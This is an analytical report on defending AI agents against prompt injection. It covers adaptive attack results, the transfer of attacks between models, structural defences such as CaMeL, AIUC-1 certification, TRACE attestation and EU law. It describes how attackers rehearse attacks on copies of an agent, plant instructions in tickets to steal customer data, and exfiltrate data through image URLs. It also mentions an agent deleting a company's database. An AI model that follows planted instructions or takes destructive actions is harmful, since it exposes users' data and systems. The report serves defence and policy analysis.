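If the shop's support agent is a standard product, an attacker can sign up for a trial, connect it to a made-up shop and practise for a week. The real shop sees none of the failed attempts. It receives only the final ticket, which could be far more likely to work than the average attack in any test. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models those attacks had first broken, the ones on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attack that took hundreds of attempts to find might therefore work half the time once found.

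Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Forty-four attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who develops attacks on the strongest model can therefore expect to break weaker ones too, without testing on them first.

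In an early demonstration of adaptive attacks in January 2025, CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to the attacks in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings. Companies have long since replaced that model, so the results don't show how well current agents resist attacks.

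The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's results from September 2026. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. Anthropic reported results for two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained the second version longer and on more varied attacks. The "probes" in the last column are a filter that inspects what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it.

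| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The stronger attacker changed the models' ranking as well as the rates. Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but it was the least resistant of the four models against the stronger one. A buyer who chose Opus 5 for its earlier score would have relied on a result that reflected the first attacker's limitations. The probes helped every model, but the attacker still eventually succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios when they were in use.

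Sampling error can't explain a change of that size. In the 2025 competition, the narrow 95% confidence interval for agents with tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, reflects only the chance variation in those participants' attempts. The uncertainty about what a better attacker could do is many times larger and can't be calculated with a formula.

Anthropic calls the stronger Shade test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may get them caught. This is a fair point about an agent a bank has built for itself, but it is less reassuring for OpenClaw or a popular support product, since anyone can install a copy and study it.

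The figures for Fable 5.1 also show why a test has to cover the product people will use. When a filter detects possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in the stronger test were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. A certificate for "Fable 5.1" would therefore mean little unless it listed the filters and fallback models that were running. Gray Swan also found that it had mislabelled some earlier runs as having no reasoning, when the model had reasoned before it answered.

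A law requiring adaptive tests would also have to settle whether testing bodies publish their attacks. Publishing them would let companies train their models to resist exactly those attacks and let criminals copy them, but keeping them secret would prevent anyone else from repeating the test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* notes that most developers of adaptive attackers don't release their code, for fear of misuse. The only attacker that others could reproduce, Siren, had a very low success rate even against older models, so a company could truthfully report that its product had survived an adaptive attack when it had only passed a weak test. The paper also found that more capable models were better at working together to devise attacks, so attackers are likely to improve along with the agents.

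Hijacking tests still expose weak products, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that comparing models can help users choose between them. A high attack success rate is strong evidence that an agent is unsafe, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Willison (2026) makes the same point about a challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

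### Checking the structure instead

Besides running hijacking tests, which measure a model's behaviour, an inspector can check what the surrounding system would let the agent do if the model obeyed every hidden instruction. If the shop's agent has no way to send anything outside the company, even a more skilled attacker can't write a ticket that makes it email the customer table to a thief.

Dziemian and colleagues concluded from their competition that training models to resist attacks isn't enough, and called for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted content from steering them. European standards may take the same approach. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that any standard implementing the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act for agents with tools will have to deal with privileges in the system's architecture, outside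 the model.

The simplest structural rule limits which abilities an agent can combine. An attacker can steal data through a hidden instruction only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to something secret and can send it out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Later that year Meta proposed a broader rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an unsupervised agent should be able to do at most two of three things in any session: read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world.

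The shop could follow such a rule by dividing the work between an agent and an ordinary program. The agent would read the ticket but have no access to the database or to email. It could only choose a category from a fixed list, such as "late delivery" or "refund", and copy out an order number. The program would check that the order belonged to the logged-in customer, look up the delivery date and fill in a standard reply. A planted paragraph could make the agent choose the wrong category, but it couldn't pass a new instruction to the program, which would accept only a listed category and a string of digits.

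The customer would lose something too, because a fixed list can't handle a complaint that nobody foresaw, and a standard reply may not answer the question. The shop could send those tickets to an employee, but each ticket it sends reduces the saving that led it to use an agent.

An inspector could check the division with the same kind of scripted test used for default settings, without devising clever attacks. The hard part is finding every way data can leave. Even with its email tool removed, an agent can leak data by loading a picture from an address that contains the stolen text, or by giving the user a link that sends the text when clicked.

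The rule also leaves some risks uncovered. An agent that reads tickets and can issue refunds may do serious damage without access to any secrets. The rule also doesn't help when a product needs the dangerous combination to work. A personal assistant that reads its owner's mail and writes the replies needs all three properties. Meta's answer in such cases is supervision, such as human approval, which the approval fatigue described earlier can weaken.

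### Separating the plan from the data

A more ambitious design lets one system read untrusted content, use private data and send messages, but controls how information moves between those steps. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one example, CaMeL, built by researchers from Google and ETH Zurich.

Suppose an employee tells the agent to find the delivery date in the courier's latest email and send it to a customer, Ms Okafor. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

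1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the courier's email, and writes a short program that lists the actions to take.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the date, the interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels that value with where it came from and who may see it.
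5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks the recipient and the labels against the company's policy.

If the courier's email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer table to a stranger, only the second model processes it. That model can't call the email tool or add a line to the program, so at worst it returns the wrong date. The planning model, which determines what actions are taken, never receives the attacker's text. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection in a similar way, because the command is complete before the untrusted data arrives.

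In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an agent without the protection completed 84%. The difference is about one in 12 of the tasks that the ordinary agent could do. Many companies would accept that loss in exchange for protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. The loss would vary with the job, because some tasks are much easier than others to plan before reading anything.

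The guarantee also covers only data flows that the policy forbids, so somebody has to write a good policy. If the shop's policy allows any employee's request to send records to any address, the records will still leave even though the interpreter enforces the policy perfectly. Requiring the user's approval in every doubtful case brings back approval fatigue.

CaMeL doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting the information itself. A false delivery date would still reach Ms Okafor through a legitimate message, and a hidden instruction in a report could distort the summary that a manager reads. Some data may also leak through side channels, where an outsider learns a secret from something other than the message, such as whether the agent visited a certain website. A bug in the interpreter could also undo the protection.

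The design works well when a trusted person states the task and the untrusted content only supplies details. But the shop's support agent starts from the ticket itself, so the planning model has no trusted request to read. A developer could write one fixed plan for each common type of ticket and let the second model choose among them. An attacker could then trigger the wrong plan but couldn't invent a new one.

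The inspector could use a structural check to establish that no ticket can make the agent send the customer table to an outside address, because the software contains no path for it. Only repeated hijacking tests could estimate how often a ticket makes the agent give the wrong delivery date or choose the wrong plan, and those estimates would have all the weaknesses described above. The shop can accept this if a wrong date is the worst result. If one of the fixed plans issues refunds, the shop also needs a firm limit on the refund amount.

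## How certification of agents works

A shop choosing between AI customer-support agents can't run thousands of hijacking attempts on each one or read the provider's source code. With certification, an outside body makes the checks once and every buyer can use the result. The best-documented scheme for agents is AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. Unlike a SOC 2 report, it requires test attacks on the agent itself. Its main weaknesses are that AIUC plays several roles in its own scheme and that agents change quickly after an audit.

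### How a provider gets an AIUC-1 certificate

A certificate usually covers a specific product, not the whole company, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified vendor. The process has five steps:

1. The provider sets the scope, meaning the product and the parts of it that the audit will cover.
2. The provider collects policies, technical settings and logs as evidence, and AIUC helps it fill any gaps.
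3. AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections and tries to make it leak data or misuse its tools.
4. An accredited auditor examines the evidence and writes a report.
5. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

Fin says the whole process takes four to ten weeks. The description of the second step comes from an account by the auditing firm Schellman on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, confirms who does the testing, auditing and issuing.

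Schellman was the first accredited auditor. The British standards company BSI now audits providers' operational controls under the scheme, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. Sensiba says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, not just a company's policies.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and the provider must undergo new technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, found no published grace period or procedure for fixing the fault when an agent fails one of these tests. A shop therefore can't tell whether an agent that failed last week would still appear as certified.

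ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to be certified. Intercom followed, with an agent that answers customers' questions much as the shop's does. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the scheme had reached accounting software by November 2026.

### What the requirements cover

The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has requirements in six areas, from data and privacy to wider harm to society. Each requirement has core measures, called "shoulds", and often extra measures, called "mays". Six of the requirements deal most directly with hidden instructions and credentials.

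| Requirement | Core measures | Extras |
|---|---|---|
| A003, data access | Limit data to what the task and the user's role call for | A unique identity for each agent, permissions for one subtask at a time |
| A008, secrets | Detect credentials in user input, keep them out of generated code, store them securely | Remove secrets from logs and saved conversations |
| B001, adversarial testing | Test at least quarterly, including with prompt injection, and assign someone to fix what the tests find | Combine these tests with the company's other security tests |
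| B006, unauthorised actions | Restrict the agent to approved services and raise an alert when it exceeds its limits | Sandboxes, checks before each tool call |
| D003, tool calls | Allow only approved functions, check their parameters, cap transactions | Human approval for sensitive operations |
| D004, tests of tool calls | Have outside experts test tool calls at least quarterly | None |

The core measures would help the shop. In AIUC's example, an agent might pay an unauthorised refund. The provider has to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that refunds have a limit and that the software records each call. A tester then tries to make the agent break those rules. This combines the two methods from the previous section, an auditor's check of the structure and a tester's attack on it.

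Several of the strongest protections are optional. Sandboxing made the clearest difference in the tests by Pirch and colleagues, and separate identities make a theft traceable, but a provider can apparently earn the certificate without either. Two certified support agents could therefore do very different amounts of damage once hijacked. A buyer would have to read both audit reports to find out which optional protections each provider chose.

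Neither B001 nor D004 sets a maximum attack success rate, which is reasonable because the rate depends heavily on the attacker. But without a published threshold, AIUC has to judge how much failure is acceptable, and buyers can't see what limit it uses.

Publicity for the scheme often mentions the number of simulated attacks, which Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* puts at more than 5,000. Mindgard explains that this number counts many versions of the same attack, such as one injection in several languages. This repetition weakens the evidence, as with the near-identical attacks in the Gray Swan competition. The number of attacks that fit the particular agent matters more. A coding agent and a voice agent have different tools, so an attack on one may be meaningless for the other.

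Requirement B003 may make agents harder to compare. Under B003, providers must limit what they publish about their models, system configurations and performance. This is reasonable security advice, because attackers could use the information, but buyers already know very little about most agents. A provider that follows B003 closely will publish a badge and keep the useful details in a report that buyers have to request.

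### The vendor's choices

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser makes three criticisms of the scheme, two of which also apply to SOC 2.

The vendor chooses the scope of the certification. Zeltser points out that the standard does not define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore pick which product to certify and leave some of its tools and data flows out of the audit. For example, a provider could certify a version of its agent that only looks up orders, then sell a shop a version that also issues refunds, possibly under the same brand name. In July, AIUC proposed a definition of an agent to the Financial Stability Board, along with a long list of the parts an assessment should cover, including credentials, memory and connected systems. Those were suggestions for banks and their regulators, and a buyer still has to check the scope of each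 certificate.

The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client to one who finds fewer. Anderson described the same problem in security evaluations 25 years ago. Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged confidence in SOC 2, and expects AIUC-1 to face the same pressure.

Schellman says it works only as an independent assessor, never as a consultant. This removes one conflict of interest, because the auditor isn't paid to fix faults it later has to judge. AIUC combines the two roles by helping providers close gaps and then testing the result.

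An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors get their work strongly affects how honestly they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the regulator assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than an agent's security, so repeat checks might catch fewer bad audits of agents. But random assignment and central payment don't depend on what the auditor is measuring, and AIUC could adopt both.

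### One company in several roles

Zeltser considers the third problem the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which helped to inflate the ratings.

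AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, told The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) that people with "skin in the game" are the ones to trust to quantify risks. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), Kvist compares the scheme to car insurance, where drivers pay less if their cars have airbags. According to Reinsurance News, AIUC ties both the price and the availability of cover to audit results.

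The reply makes economic sense. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument about the developers of the most advanced AI, proposing compulsory liability insurance as a better check than auditors chosen by the developers. An insurer that covers a dangerous customer loses money when it has to pay claims, while an auditor that approves one usually still keeps its fee.

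How well the argument fits AIUC depends on how much of its own money it could lose. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. A partner company issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC sets the terms and earns a commission, which may rise if claims stay low.

As an invented example, suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year, and AIUC receives 15% of that plus a $5,000 bonus in a year with few claims. If a hijacked agent leaks customer data and causes a $2 million claim, the insurer loses that amount and AIUC loses its bonus. AIUC would lose more over time, since an insurer that kept paying such claims would end the partnership. Still, the insurer bears most of the loss, while AIUC runs the tests. The insurer therefore has the stronger reason to demand strict testing, and it would be reassuring to know that it checks AIUC's work.

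Kvist also told Goldman that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. In the United States, insurers fund the best-known independent crash tests, and the institute that runs them buys most of the cars itself. Unlike a provider seeking certification for its agent, a carmaker can't choose which car to submit or switch to a more lenient tester. An equivalent institute for agents would buy an ordinary subscription to each popular support agent, test the agent and publish the result whether or not the provider liked it.

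Some of the companies involved also have more than one role. IT Brief New Zealand reports that UiPath holds a certificate and helped to shape the requirements. Fieldguide holds one for its agents, and its software supports AIUC-1 audits (Fieldguide, 2026). Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a young industry, because the people who understand agents best tend to work for companies that sell them. The overlaps are not evidence that any certificate was undeserved.

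AIUC disclosed to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside audits, and warned that relying on a few testing companies or methods could cause "correlated false confidence". For example, if AIUC's tests all miss one kind of attack, every agent it certifies could be vulnerable to it.

The scheme has gained some outside backing since Zeltser wrote. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, partnered with AIUC in October 2026. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as a combination of the two schemes. This weakens Zeltser's objection that AIUC-1 rests only on AIUC's own authority, but it doesn't by itself change who picks the auditor or who runs the attacks.

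### Other standards

Providers can also use broader schemes, but these mostly assess something other than how an agent behaves under attack.

| Scheme | What it assesses | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A specific agent product | AIUC tests it and an accredited auditor reviews the evidence |
| SOC 2 | A company's general security controls | An accounting firm |
| ISO 42001 | The way a company manages AI | An accredited certification body |
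| EN 304 223 | An AI model or system, from design to retirement | The provider or an assessor it hires |
| STAR for AI | A company's controls for its AI services | The company itself at the first level, a certification body at the second |

In January 2026, ETSI published EN 304 223, a finished European standard with 13 principles for the security of AI models and systems. It grew out of a British code of practice, as did EN 303 645, the ETSI standard that set the detailed password rule for connected devices. Its companion, TS 104 216, covers assessment, much as TS 103 701 does for devices.

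ETSI is an independent, not-for-profit association. Its members are largely companies, but it doesn't sell insurance or test products, so it avoids AIUC's conflict of interest. Certifying products against a standard also requires somebody to accredit assessors, decide what counts as a pass and withdraw certificates from products that no longer qualify. ETSI's EN 304 223 covers AI in general, so an assessor would have to work out what a broad principle means for a support agent with a refund tool. Device regulators faced the same choice between broad duties and narrow tests, and found narrow tests far easier to enforce.

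The Cloud Security Alliance started STAR for AI in October 2025. At the first level, a company answers a long questionnaire and publishes its answers. The second level also requires ISO 42001 certification. Publishing the answers costs a small provider little and lets competitors and researchers challenge them, but they are still the company's own claims. An ISO 42001 certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI risks. It does not show that the company's agent will ignore malicious instructions in a ticket.

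A provider may choose a certification scheme based on price. Mindgard found no list price for AIUC-1 and considers it realistic mainly for large businesses, since the provider must pay for the audit, repeated tests and its own engineers' time. A volunteer project may have no one to cover these costs. If buyers required AIUC-1, they could exclude open-source agents whose settings are safer than those of certified rivals.

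### Whether certificates track security

AIUC-1 is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents suffer fewer breaches. Older schemes give mixed evidence.

The TRUSTe website seal is the clearest example of certification failing. Edelman found that sites with the seal were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He didn't find the same problem with BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter checks. The contrast suggests that a voluntary scheme attracts bad applicants when it is easy to pass, and that stricter checks can keep them out.

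Cyber Essentials is a British government certification scheme for organisations of any size. It covers five basic protections, including firewalls, secure settings and prompt updates. The organisation answers a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, and a higher level adds hands-on tests. The UK government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

That figure probably overstates the scheme's effect, because companies that seek certification may already be more careful than their competitors. But a difference that large is hard to explain by this alone, and the scheme's design gives a plausible reason for it. Each of the five controls directly blocks a common kind of attack, so an organisation that really has them is safer even if it applied only to win a contract. The tests of default settings described earlier would work the same way for agents, because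 a sandbox would protect a company even if it turned it on only to pass an audit.

The LiteLLM breach described earlier is a warning about relying on AI suppliers' certifications. The company advertised two, but they mainly cover how a company manages security, so they gave customers little evidence about the security of a particular software release.

Agent certificates can be hard to interpret, as the coding agent Cursor shows. Cursor was running when PocketOS lost its database in April 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found that Cursor's security page listed only a SOC 2 report in July but had added AIUC-1 and two ISO certifications by late August. Since the page listed AIUC-1 only after the database was deleted, the deletion isn't evidence against that certificate.

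The certificate also doesn't rule out a similar deletion in the future. Railway had issued a token with far too much power and PocketOS had left it in a file, but Cursor's audit covered neither company. A careful buyer would ask for the report, which Cursor offers on request, and look for a test in which the agent finds a stray token while doing another job. If the report contains no such test, the certificate provides little evidence about the PocketOS problem.

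AIUC could eventually supply better evidence than any of these schemes, because it should learn from its insurance business which agents lead to claims. It could publish the number of claims per certified agent each year. It could also publish how many certificates it has refused or withdrawn, since a scheme that never refuses anyone would look a lot like the TRUSTe seal.

### When the agent changes after the audit

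An agent that passes a security test in January may have a new model, new instructions and new tools by June, whereas a camera that passes a password test will still have the same factory password. The provider can often make all the changes to the agent on its own servers, without the customer doing anything.

AIUC-1 handles changes to an agent partly through the provider's own procedures. Under requirement E004, the provider must define which changes need approval and name the person who approves each kind. Examples include choosing a new model, adding or removing safeguards, and changes that move the agent's test scores by 10% in either direction. Under requirement C002, the provider must also test such changes internally before they go live. Neither requires an outside tester to look at the new version first.

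The quarterly tests have to catch what the provider missed. A provider that changes its agent every two weeks releases about 26 versions a year, and four rounds of tests can cover at most four of them. A harmful change made at a random moment would run for six or seven weeks on average before the next round, and for up to three months. That is much better than waiting for a yearly audit, but it is still a long time for an agent that handles tickets from strangers every day.

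In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC went further than its own requirements. It listed changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including changes to permissions, memory and the threat environment. It also said a bank can usually limit retesting to the affected checks, provided it can show that the rest of the system is unchanged. The same approach would make frequent retesting affordable for certified agents.

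| Change | What could get worse | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Resistance to hidden instructions | Hijacking tests |
| New instructions or filters | Resistance to hidden instructions | Hijacking tests |
| New tool | The damage a hijacked agent can do | Scripted tests of permissions, then hijacking tests aimed at the tool |
| New source of outside text | The ways an attacker can reach the agent | Hijacking tests through that source |
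| Broader credential | The records and actions within reach | Scripted requests for forbidden records |

A provider could run the scripted tests automatically on every release. Hijacking tests cost more, and their results are less certain. A sensible scheme might let a provider correct a spelling mistake in a standard reply without telling anyone, but suspend the certificate if the agent gained an untested refund tool.

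The last row is the hardest for any certificate to cover, because the shop grants the credential. If the provider certified its agent with access to one customer's orders and the shop gives it the whole customer table, the agent is running under conditions the auditor never saw. AIUC acknowledged to the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use is properly set up, and that the bank remains responsible. A bank can employ people to check the setup, but a small shop probably can't. The shop would benefit from a certificate that listed the widest permissions the auditor had tested, in terms a shopkeeper could compare with the agent's settings.

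A certificate can also go out of date while the agent stays the same, because attackers improve. Successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 jumped because the attacker got better, not because the model changed. A quarterly test that repeated last year's attacks would miss such an increase.

### Signed records of what ran

A buyer could ask for technical proof of which version is running instead of trusting the provider to report its changes. Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an open specification for such proof. According to *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026), the security company OPAQUE developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026.

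TRACE relies on attestation, in which a computer's hardware vouches for the software it is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. The agent runs in a part of the computer's memory that the processor encrypts, so even the cloud company hosting it can't read the contents.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The system combines the fingerprint with details of the policies, kinds of data and tools involved, and signs the record using a key that the hardware protects.
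4. A separate program, the verifier, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.
5. The buyer relies on the verifier's answer, and a public or shared log makes later tampering easy to detect.

If the provider's certificate included the fingerprint of the version that AIUC tested, the shop could check automatically whether it was using that version. If the provider quietly removed a filter to make the agent faster, the fingerprints would no longer match. The records would also help after a breach, because an investigator could establish which policy was in force without relying on the provider's account. AIUC also recommends relying on records of what an agent did rather than on the model's explanation of its reasoning, since the explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.

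A signed record can't show that the approved version is safe. If an attacker plants a ticket that tricks the agent into emailing him the customer table, and the policy allows that email, TRACE will produce a genuine record of approved software following an approved policy. Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, says that widespread use of TRACE would let people control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". But that control depends on how well the policy is written, and the proof is available only after the email has been sent.

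The evidence may also have a gap when the model runs on another company's computers, as it does for many agents. A record from the agent's machine can show which model the agent requested, but only a record from the model company's machine could show which model answered. The shop would need matching evidence from both machines.

The hardware behind this kind of proof can also fail. In 2024, researchers demonstrated BadRAM, an attack that defeats the proof on AMD processors using cheap equipment and physical access to the server. AMD released a fix. A dishonest provider with its own servers has that physical access, so the proof is stronger when an unrelated cloud company runs the machines.

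Poireault reports that developers had downloaded TRACE's software library nearly 135,000 times within ten weeks of its introduction in June 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems often fetch the same library repeatedly. The figure also doesn't measure how many agents produce records that anybody checks.

If a certificate were tied to an exact fingerprint, a provider that fixed a serious flaw would lose its certified status, so it might delay the fix until the next quarterly test. The scheme could avoid this by letting the provider keep its certificate for a week or two after a security fix, while the provider repeats the scripted tests and AIUC repeats the relevant attacks. The provider would have to publish the new fingerprint immediately so that buyers could tell an announced fix from an unexplained change.

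## The EU Cyber Resilience Act applied to agents

Certificates such as AIUC-1 are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a legal condition for selling most hardware and software in the EU. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. They will cover agents that companies sell for people to install, and the Act's definitions are probably broad enough to include prompt injection. But the Act does not cover many hosted agents, which run only on the provider's servers, or most open-source agents that nobody monetises.

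In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the Act with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Regulators are likely to follow the guidance, although it isn't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Installed and hosted agents

The Act applies to a "product with digital elements", which means hardware or software that connects to a device or network, plus certain remote processing that it depends on. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the guidance, software counts as a product if users obtain it and run it on their own systems, but not if it runs remotely and users only access it. A coding agent on a developer's laptop is therefore a product, while a support agent that a shop reaches only through a web browser is not.

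An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), referred to making software available "for download or remote access". That wording would have given regulators a better argument for applying the Act to hosted agents.

Some remote software is still covered because an installed product needs it. The security consultancy behind Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

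1. The processing happens at a distance from the user's product.
2. Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
3. The manufacturer developed the software, or someone else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

On this test, the same language model can be part of one product and not of another. Claude Code runs on the developer's machine but can't work without a model, and Anthropic makes both, so the model on Anthropic's servers probably counts as part of the product. If another company sells a similar program that uses the same model, the model is an outside service. That company still has to assess the risk of relying on it, but the Act's requirements don't apply to the model itself.

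A hosted support agent could be covered in the same way if its provider also supplies something to install. DLA Piper (2026), writing before the final guidance, suggested that a local component that works only with the vendor's back-end may form a single product with it. The agent might therefore be covered if the shop installs a connector that links its database to the agent. That reasoning would not apply if the shop pasted a database key into a web form, because the provider would have supplied nothing to install, although an attacker could use a planted ticket to steal the same customer table in either case.

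Hosted services fall mainly under the EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers how organisations manage security rather than the security of individual products. It generally applies to cloud companies only if they are medium-sized or larger. A start-up with 20 employees and modest revenue could therefore host support agents for thousands of shops without product duties under the Cyber Resilience Act or security duties under NIS2. Data protection law would still apply to the customers' addresses.

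### Who counts as the manufacturer

Most of the duties apply to the manufacturer, which is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. For an agent, this is usually the provider. Many agents combine parts from several sources, such as a rented model, an open-source runtime and a purchased email tool. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a company assembling components into a new product under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product.

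According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the guidance, the company doesn't become responsible for making each open-source component comply individually. But it must check the components with due care, for example by reviewing their security update history or running extra tests. If it finds a flaw, it must tell whoever maintains the component.

The shop is normally a user. If it builds an agent only for itself, it isn't supplying a product. But it may become a manufacturer if it adds a refund tool to an agent it bought and sells the result to other shops. Its duties would cover only the refund tool if the rest of the agent's security stayed the same, but that seems unlikely because the tool would let a hijacked agent pay out money.

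The Act therefore does little about the credentials that deployers grant. In the PocketOS case, the Act's product duties would have applied most clearly to the maker of Cursor, not to Railway, which issued the token as a hosted service, or to PocketOS, which was only a user.

Marketplaces for extensions may also fall outside the Act. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it. A developer who sells a skill for an agent would be the skill's manufacturer, but a marketplace that only stores free skills would probably have no product duties for them.

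### Open-source agents and their stewards

Under the Act, open-source software must have publicly available source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The manufacturer's duties apply only if someone supplies it commercially. Orrick's summary of the guidance, together with the Act itself, leads to these results:

| How someone offers the agent | Main duties |
|---|---|
| An individual publishes it free and earns nothing from it | None |
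| A foundation or company gives sustained support to a free agent meant for commercial use | Those of a steward |
| A company charges for one version and offers another free | A manufacturer's for the paid version, a steward's for the free one |
| Its maker uses the free agent to make money from other services | A manufacturer's |
| Another company builds it into a paid product | A manufacturer's for the whole product |

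Accepting donations usually doesn't make a project commercial, but requiring users' personal data can if the maker uses the data for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Paid support is harder to classify. Under the recitals, charging more for technical support than it costs to provide may be a sign of commercial activity, while Orrick reports that offering separate paid support doesn't by itself put the software on the market. A project that depends on consultancy fees would be relying on guidance that a court need not follow.

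An open-source steward is an organisation that gives a project sustained support and plays a main role in keeping it viable. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. It doesn't have to ensure that the software meets the Act's security requirements, and regulators can't fine it. It also can't give the software a CE mark, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU rules.

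If nobody monetises OpenClaw, the Act's rule on defaults wouldn't apply to its open Docker setup. A company that sold a packaged version would have to fix the setting or justify it.

### What an agent must do when it ships

Annex I of the Act lists the security requirements, which manufacturers apply based on a risk assessment. A weather assistant and an agent with a key to a company's database therefore need different levels of protection. Four of the requirements are most relevant to agents.

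Annex I requires the product to have a "secure by default configuration". For an agent, this could mean a sandbox that is on from the start and a control panel that accepts only local connections. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise for a tailor-made product, but that exception wouldn't cover a support agent sold in standard form to thousands of shops. The annex doesn't list the safe settings, so an inspector would need concrete tests such as those described earlier.

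The manufacturer must supply the product "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This requirement clearly rules out shipping an agent with a published flaw that lets a website steal the owner's token, but it is harder to apply to a weakness that every agent shares to some degree.

Products must also ensure "protection from unauthorised access" through measures such as authentication and access management. A control panel that accepts commands from anyone would fail this requirement. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a planted ticket, because the ticket's author never logs in and the agent fetches the data with its own valid credential. Another part of Annex I fits this attack better because it requires products to protect data, commands and settings against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised.

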